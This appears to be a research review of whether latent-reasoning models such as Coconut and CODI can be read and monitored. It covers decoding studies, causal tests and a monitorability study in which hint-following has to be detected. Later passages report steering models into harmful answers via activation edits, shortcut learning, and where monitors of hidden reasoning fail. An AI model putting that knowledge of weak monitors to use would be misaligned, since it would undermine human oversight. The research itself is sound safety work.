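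An easier first experiment would be to apply a translator trained on Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. A translator can write fluent text that doesn't match the vector, so the text alone wouldn't show whether the transfer had worked. The reconstructor offers a better test. If it reproduced DiffusionGemma's activations much less accurately than Gemma 4's, researchers would know not to trust the descriptions.

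## Reading models that reason in continuous vectors

The steps in a continuous-thought model's trace come in a fixed order, unlike those in DiffusionGemma's, but they are harder to interpret. Each step is a raw activation instead of an average of token embeddings, and training doesn't require it to resemble a word.

Most of the research concerns two designs, Coconut and CODI. Both put a fixed number of vectors, usually five or six, between the question and the answer. Researchers disagree about what these vectors do. Some have decoded correct intermediate results from them, while others have swapped or removed them and found that the model usually gave the same answer.

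### How Coconut and CODI learn to reason without writing

Coconut begins as a model that writes out its reasoning. Its developers then replace the written steps with vectors in stages, starting with the first step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, use a problem that shows how this works. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the model has to calculate the total time. With one vector per step, training would go through these stages:

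| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | vector, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | vector, vector, then 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | vector, vector, vector |

The training loss counts only the text that remains, which at the last stage is just the answer. At stage 1, the model has to write 30 + 40 = 70 without having written the 30 first, so a vector that encodes the 30 would help. But the loss doesn't specify how the vector should encode it, and the model could also recompute the 30 from the question.

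CODI learns in a single stage, with one network in two roles. As the teacher, it writes out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces vectors and then the answer. The loss has three parts:

loss = teacher's text loss + student's answer loss + δ · |h_teacher − h_student|

Here h is the activation at one token just before the answer, and δ sets the weight of the last term. This term pushes the student towards the state the teacher reaches after writing out its reasoning. The teacher's activation is a fixed target, so the comparison changes only the student's side. CODI also passes each vector through a small network before feeding it back in.

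CODI's loss constrains the state just before the answer, not the individual vectors. Coconut's middle training stages connect the vectors more closely to particular reasoning steps. Both methods start from a pretrained language model and learn from written solutions, which may leave readable traces in the vectors even though neither method rewards readability. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to decode.

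### Finding arithmetic steps in the vectors

These vectors come from the last layer, so the logit lens doesn't have to skip any layers. For the Carmen problem, 3 and 10 are among the top three tokens for one of Coconut's vectors, and 30 is the top token for the next. A later vector decodes mainly to 5 and 8, the one after it to 40, and a final one to 70.

To find out how common this is, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B. They used GSM8k-Aug, a set of about 386,000 grade-school math problems with worked solutions. For each test problem, they searched the top ten tokens of every vector for a complete correct solution. They worked backward from the answer and required the numbers used in each step to appear before its result.

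The GPT-2 version of Coconut had the standard solution in its vectors for 54% of the problems it answered correctly. This rose to 65% when the researchers accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also let the search use numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with numbers from the question but only 8% to 17% without them. Their vectors usually held the results of calculations but not the numbers that went into them.

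As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. This control makes the lenient search look stricter than it is, because the correct solution's first step always uses numbers from the question, while a solution to another problem usually doesn't. A fairer control would use wrong solutions built from the same question, such as 10 × 8 = 80.

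A second method doesn't need a known solution. The researchers took the top number in a vector as the result of a step and looked for a calculation that could have produced it. They then changed one number in the question to see whether the result changed as predicted. For example, if Carmen solved 6 crosswords instead of 3, the vector that gave 30 should give 60. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, every step in the solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correctly answered problems, and all three in 67%. Verified solutions were up to 62 percentage points less common for incorrectly answered problems.

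These checks show that a vector responds to the right numbers, but not that the model uses the vector to produce its answer. In December 2025, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B uses its vectors this way, in a post on whether current interpretability tools work on latent reasoning. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the team used the logit lens to find intermediate results and activation patching to confirm that the model's answers depended on them. In three-step problems, the third and fifth vectors held the first two results.

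### Longer calculations leave fewer visible steps

The vectors don't form a full chain when a calculation gets longer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task in which they knew every intermediate value:

s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For example, if the inputs are 7, 9 and 4, the first update gives 7 · 9 + 1 = 64, which becomes 14 after subtracting 50. The second gives 14 · 4 + 1 = 57, which becomes 7. The logit lens showed the intermediate value (here 14) in all six vectors, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. The model picked up the last input (4) separately, through attention just before answering, and combined it there with the intermediate value.

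With three updates, both intermediate values appeared. With four or more updates, only the last one or two values appeared, even with 31 updates. Changing the number of vectors from 1 to 20 didn't make more of them appear on these long problems.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the past the model needs to track. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only five results, so ten different starting values lead to each one. After such a step, most of the earlier history no longer matters. With a modulus of 50, about 59% of the possible multipliers erase some information, so a model can often do well by tracking only the last few steps. When the modulus is prime, such as 41, no multiplier erases anything and the answer depends on every input.

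With prime moduli, the intermediate values disappeared from the vectors in long problems, and accuracy fell sharply. Because the model was mostly failing, the missing values are not evidence that it had a successful method that couldn't be read from the vectors. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task that used arbitrary functions instead of multiplication. Both tasks are artificial and the model is tiny, so the result may not predict what happens on word problems.

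### The tree-search dispute

The best-known claim about Coconut concerns ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. A question might include the facts that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, along with many irrelevant ones. The model has to work out which category Tom belongs to.

The original Coconut paper suggested that the model's vectors explore several chains of categories at once. This would resemble breadth-first search, which checks everything one step from Tom, then everything two steps away, and so on. A vector could hold several branches, unlike a written step, which normally commits to one. The accuracy figures in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication with GPT-2 seemed to support this idea. Coconut solved 98.0% of the puzzles, compared with 74.2% for a model that wrote out its reasoning.

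The original paper found that the first vector gave most of its probability to one category and some to the second and third candidates. The second vector was more concentrated, as if the search had ruled out some branches. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top-ranked category was already the model's final answer. The pattern could show a model becoming more confident in an answer it reached while reading the question.

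When made to answer before finishing their latent reasoning, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any vectors to give the same answer as they did with all six. This was tested on two similar sets of puzzles, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it to keep the same answer.

Coconut's high score seems to come from its training rather than its use of vectors. Coconut is trained on worked solutions, unlike a model trained only on questions and answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained new models that could each answer directly, write out their reasoning or use vectors, so all three modes shared the same training. On ProsQA, Coconut scored the same with vectors as when answering directly, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

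Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether Coconut's apparent search depends on its continuous thoughts. They trained a version of GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the vectors with learned pause tokens, so the model never fed an activation back in. It showed the same apparent search, with more probability on the correct branch and less uncertainty at the second step. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but was sometimes trained on stages out of order showed the reverse trend. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the order of training, not on continuous thoughts.

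Aswal and colleagues also removed the vectors or pause tokens from the trained models, on both ProsQA and grade-school math:

| Model | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, removed | Math, normal | Math, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

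These results don't rule out a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the models might search while reading the question, or might use the vectors when available and another method otherwise. Continuous thoughts can also support a search in principle. Earlier work showed mathematically how a vector could hold an average of all the categories within reach, and found signs of this in a two-layer model trained from scratch. A 2026 study that Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite found the same difference on ProsQA, where models trained from scratch searched and models fine-tuned from a pretrained one did not. It isn't clear whether this holds for models with more than two layers.

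### Swapping and perturbing the vectors

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest negative claim in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, where they describe Coconut's vectors as placeholders. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, once with written reasoning and once with five vectors. They then had the models answer MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and swapped the reasoning between questions.

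| Model | Written reasoning | After swap | Coconut vectors | After swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Swapping the written reasoning changed 53% to 75% of the answers, while swapping the vectors changed 8% to 23%. The vectors mattered little here, but the test was likely to give that result because the models had learned to use vectors on PrOntoQA, where smaller models don't need them, and were then tested on unrelated questions that a model can often answer from memory.

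Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models into answering harmful requests. Changing the activations of the written reasoning worked up to 58% of the time, while changing Coconut's vectors worked at most 10%. The gap was large in the Llama models but small in Qwen (11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for Coconut).

Another experiment tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was C about 75% of the time. On balanced questions, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with roughly 30% after normal training. A similar experiment used questions that require combining several facts, with added passages that hinted at the answer. After one round of training, when the model still wrote out its reasoning, misleading passages led it to give the wrong answer they suggested in about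 20% of its predictions. From the second round, when vectors began to replace the text, this rose to nearly 100%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the vectors. But the model had also seen the biased data more often by then, and they don't report training a model with written reasoning for just as long. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that Coconut can learn a shortcut, but not that it learns one more easily than an ordinary model.

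They also found that Coconut's vectors lie far from the embeddings of ordinary tokens, which they take as another sign that the vectors are hard to interpret. But the same was true of a model without any Coconut training. The logit lens can read activations from the last layer even if they don't resemble the embeddings that enter the first layer.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They studied Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and described the vectors as faithful, compressed versions of written steps. A linear map could turn the vectors into good approximations of the model's activations when it writes out the same steps.

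Their causal results are less favorable. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%, which is weak support for their claim that the early vectors are "causal hubs". Moving a whole set of vectors from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. They argue that the vectors still transfer a plan, because the vectors scored higher than written reasoning (48.3% against 30.0%) on a measure of whether the transfer pushed the model towards the other problem's answer.

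Edits to an early vector had the largest effects. When Chang and colleagues moved this vector in a direction that favored the correct answer, 21.5% to 24.1% of answers changed. This shows that the vector can influence the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

### Task, training and model size

The task explains much of the disagreement. Aswal and colleagues tested Coconut and CODI with the same base model, and removing the vectors hurt both designs badly on math but not on ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same difference between tasks in GPT-2 and Llama. The most negative results come from models that learned to use vectors on logic puzzles, while the clearest decoding results come from arithmetic, where each step has one correct number, often a single token.

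Training also affects how much the vectors help. When Aswal and colleagues mixed up Coconut's training stages, the model did better at math without its vectors than with them. On GSM8k-Aug, the three-mode models did at most 5.9 percentage points better with vectors than when answering directly, and in two of the four cases they did slightly worse. Cywiński and colleagues had measured a gain of about 4.9 points in a similar model. When developers trained separate models to reason with vectors and to answer directly, the gap was 24.7 points.

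Removing the vectors from a standard model exaggerates their contribution. Coconut's math score fell to 7.7% without them, but a GPT-2 model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer directly scored 16.8%. The end of Coconut's training included no examples without vectors, so some of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar format.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. In the test that changed numbers in the question, verified solutions were up to 49 percentage points less common for Coconut with Llama 3.2 1B than with GPT-2. For CODI, the difference was no more than 8 points, so size alone can't explain the drop. The small effects that Chang and colleagues found in larger models might mean that these models can solve grade-school problems while reading the question. But those models were also trained differently from GPT-2, and the researchers intervened differently. Training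 Coconut on the same math problems at several sizes, with a direct-answer mode at each size, would separate these explanations.

The studies also measure different things. A vector can hold the number 30 even if the model has another way to get it, so decoding the number successfully doesn't contradict finding that removal is harmless.

### Monitoring the decoded text

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether decoded vectors are good enough for monitoring in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They gave each model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and a monitor had to tell whether this hint had changed the model's answer.

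All the models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One wrote out its reasoning, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI that adds a decoder during training to reconstruct each written step from the matching vector. The researchers used this decoder as a verbalizer, and the logit lens as a simpler one.

The original CODI model didn't follow hints on math problems, and its accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all the models to use hints, which raised CODI's accuracy with a hint to 94.5% and barely changed its accuracy without one. This made the models comparable, but their use of hints is an artificial result of the fine-tuning.

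The table gives each monitor's AUC. The text monitor is a fine-tuned language model, and the activation monitor is a probe applied at the answer. The values are approximate because they come from published scores on other datasets and reported differences from the original datasets.

| Task | Model | Visible text | Logit lens text | Trained decoder text | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
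| Math | Written reasoning | 0.92 | – | – | 0.91 |
| Math | CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | – | 0.90 |
| Math | SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Everyday questions | Written reasoning | 0.68 | – | – | 0.81 |
| Everyday questions | CODI | 0.78 | 0.77 | – | 0.91 |
| Everyday questions | SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

CODI and SIM-CoT write out only their answers. Adding the logit lens text nearly closed the gap to written reasoning on math, but didn't help on everyday questions. On those questions, the lens produced mostly short, unreadable tokens, and SIM-CoT's decoder gave nearly the same uninformative output, beginning with "People", for every vector.

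Written reasoning also did poorly on everyday questions. In math, the hint often left a visible contradiction. When the hint had changed the answer, that answer didn't match the last calculation in 79% of cases, compared with 4% of cases where the hint hadn't changed it. On everyday questions, the model could more easily write a plausible argument for whatever answer the hint suggested, and the figures were 26% and 7%. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

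The trained decoder's surprisingly poor results may be due to its training objective. Developers trained it specifically to put the vectors into words, but the objective rewards it for writing the expected step. Unlike in a natural language autoencoder, nothing has to rebuild the vector from the text, so the decoder could learn to write a typical step without using much information from the vector.

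Activation probes were the best option in most cases, but their performance depended on the type of question. On a different set of everyday questions, the probe's AUC fell from about 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from about 0.78 to 0.53, close to chance, for SIM-CoT. The performance of math monitors dropped much less on new problems.

### Why a decoded token needs a causal test

A monitor can work well with a token that merely accompanies the behavior it is meant to detect, but an explanation has to identify what causes the behavior. If a researcher says that Coconut multiplied 10 by 3, stored the 30 in a vector and later added it to 40, that explanation is correct only if the stored 30 affects the answer.

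The logit lens can't establish whether the model uses the value it reads in a vector. In Liang and Pan's two-step task, it showed the correct intermediate value in all six vectors. Blocking the answer position from attending to the vectors and the markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Restoring access to any one of the first four vectors brought back most of the accuracy, but restoring access to only the fifth or sixth did not, even though the correct value was readable in both.

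Intermediate results can also be decoded from models that don't feed vectors back in. Aswal and colleagues trained a pause-token model that, on math, had correct intermediate results at its pause positions more often than CODI did in its vectors. These results may still be part of a real calculation, because a model can compute at pause positions too, and removing the pauses lowered accuracy. But they can't be evidence that feeding vectors back in creates a scratchpad, since the pause-token model never does that.

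The Carmen problem allows a more demanding test. A researcher could run a second version in which she solves 6 crosswords, so that the vector holds 60, and copy that vector into the original run. If the model adds the stored number to 40, its answer should change from 70 to 100. A change to some other answer would be weaker evidence, because damaging the vector can also cause that.

If the answer stays at 70, the vector may still matter. Later vectors could also hold the 30, or the model could recalculate it from the numbers in the question. Aswal and colleagues found signs of such overlap on math problems. After they changed the question, restoring a single vector usually recovered little of the original output, while restoring all of them together recovered much more. On ProsQA, even restoring all the vectors together recovered nothing.

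Aswal and colleagues recommend testing for causal effects first, then interpreting the parts that have them. They also point out that the result of a causal test can fit more than one explanation, and that the test can put a model in a state it would never normally reach. In one experiment, they amplified the most influential directions in Coconut's vectors by up to 100 times. This changed some answers on ProsQA, although removing the same directions had left accuracy intact.
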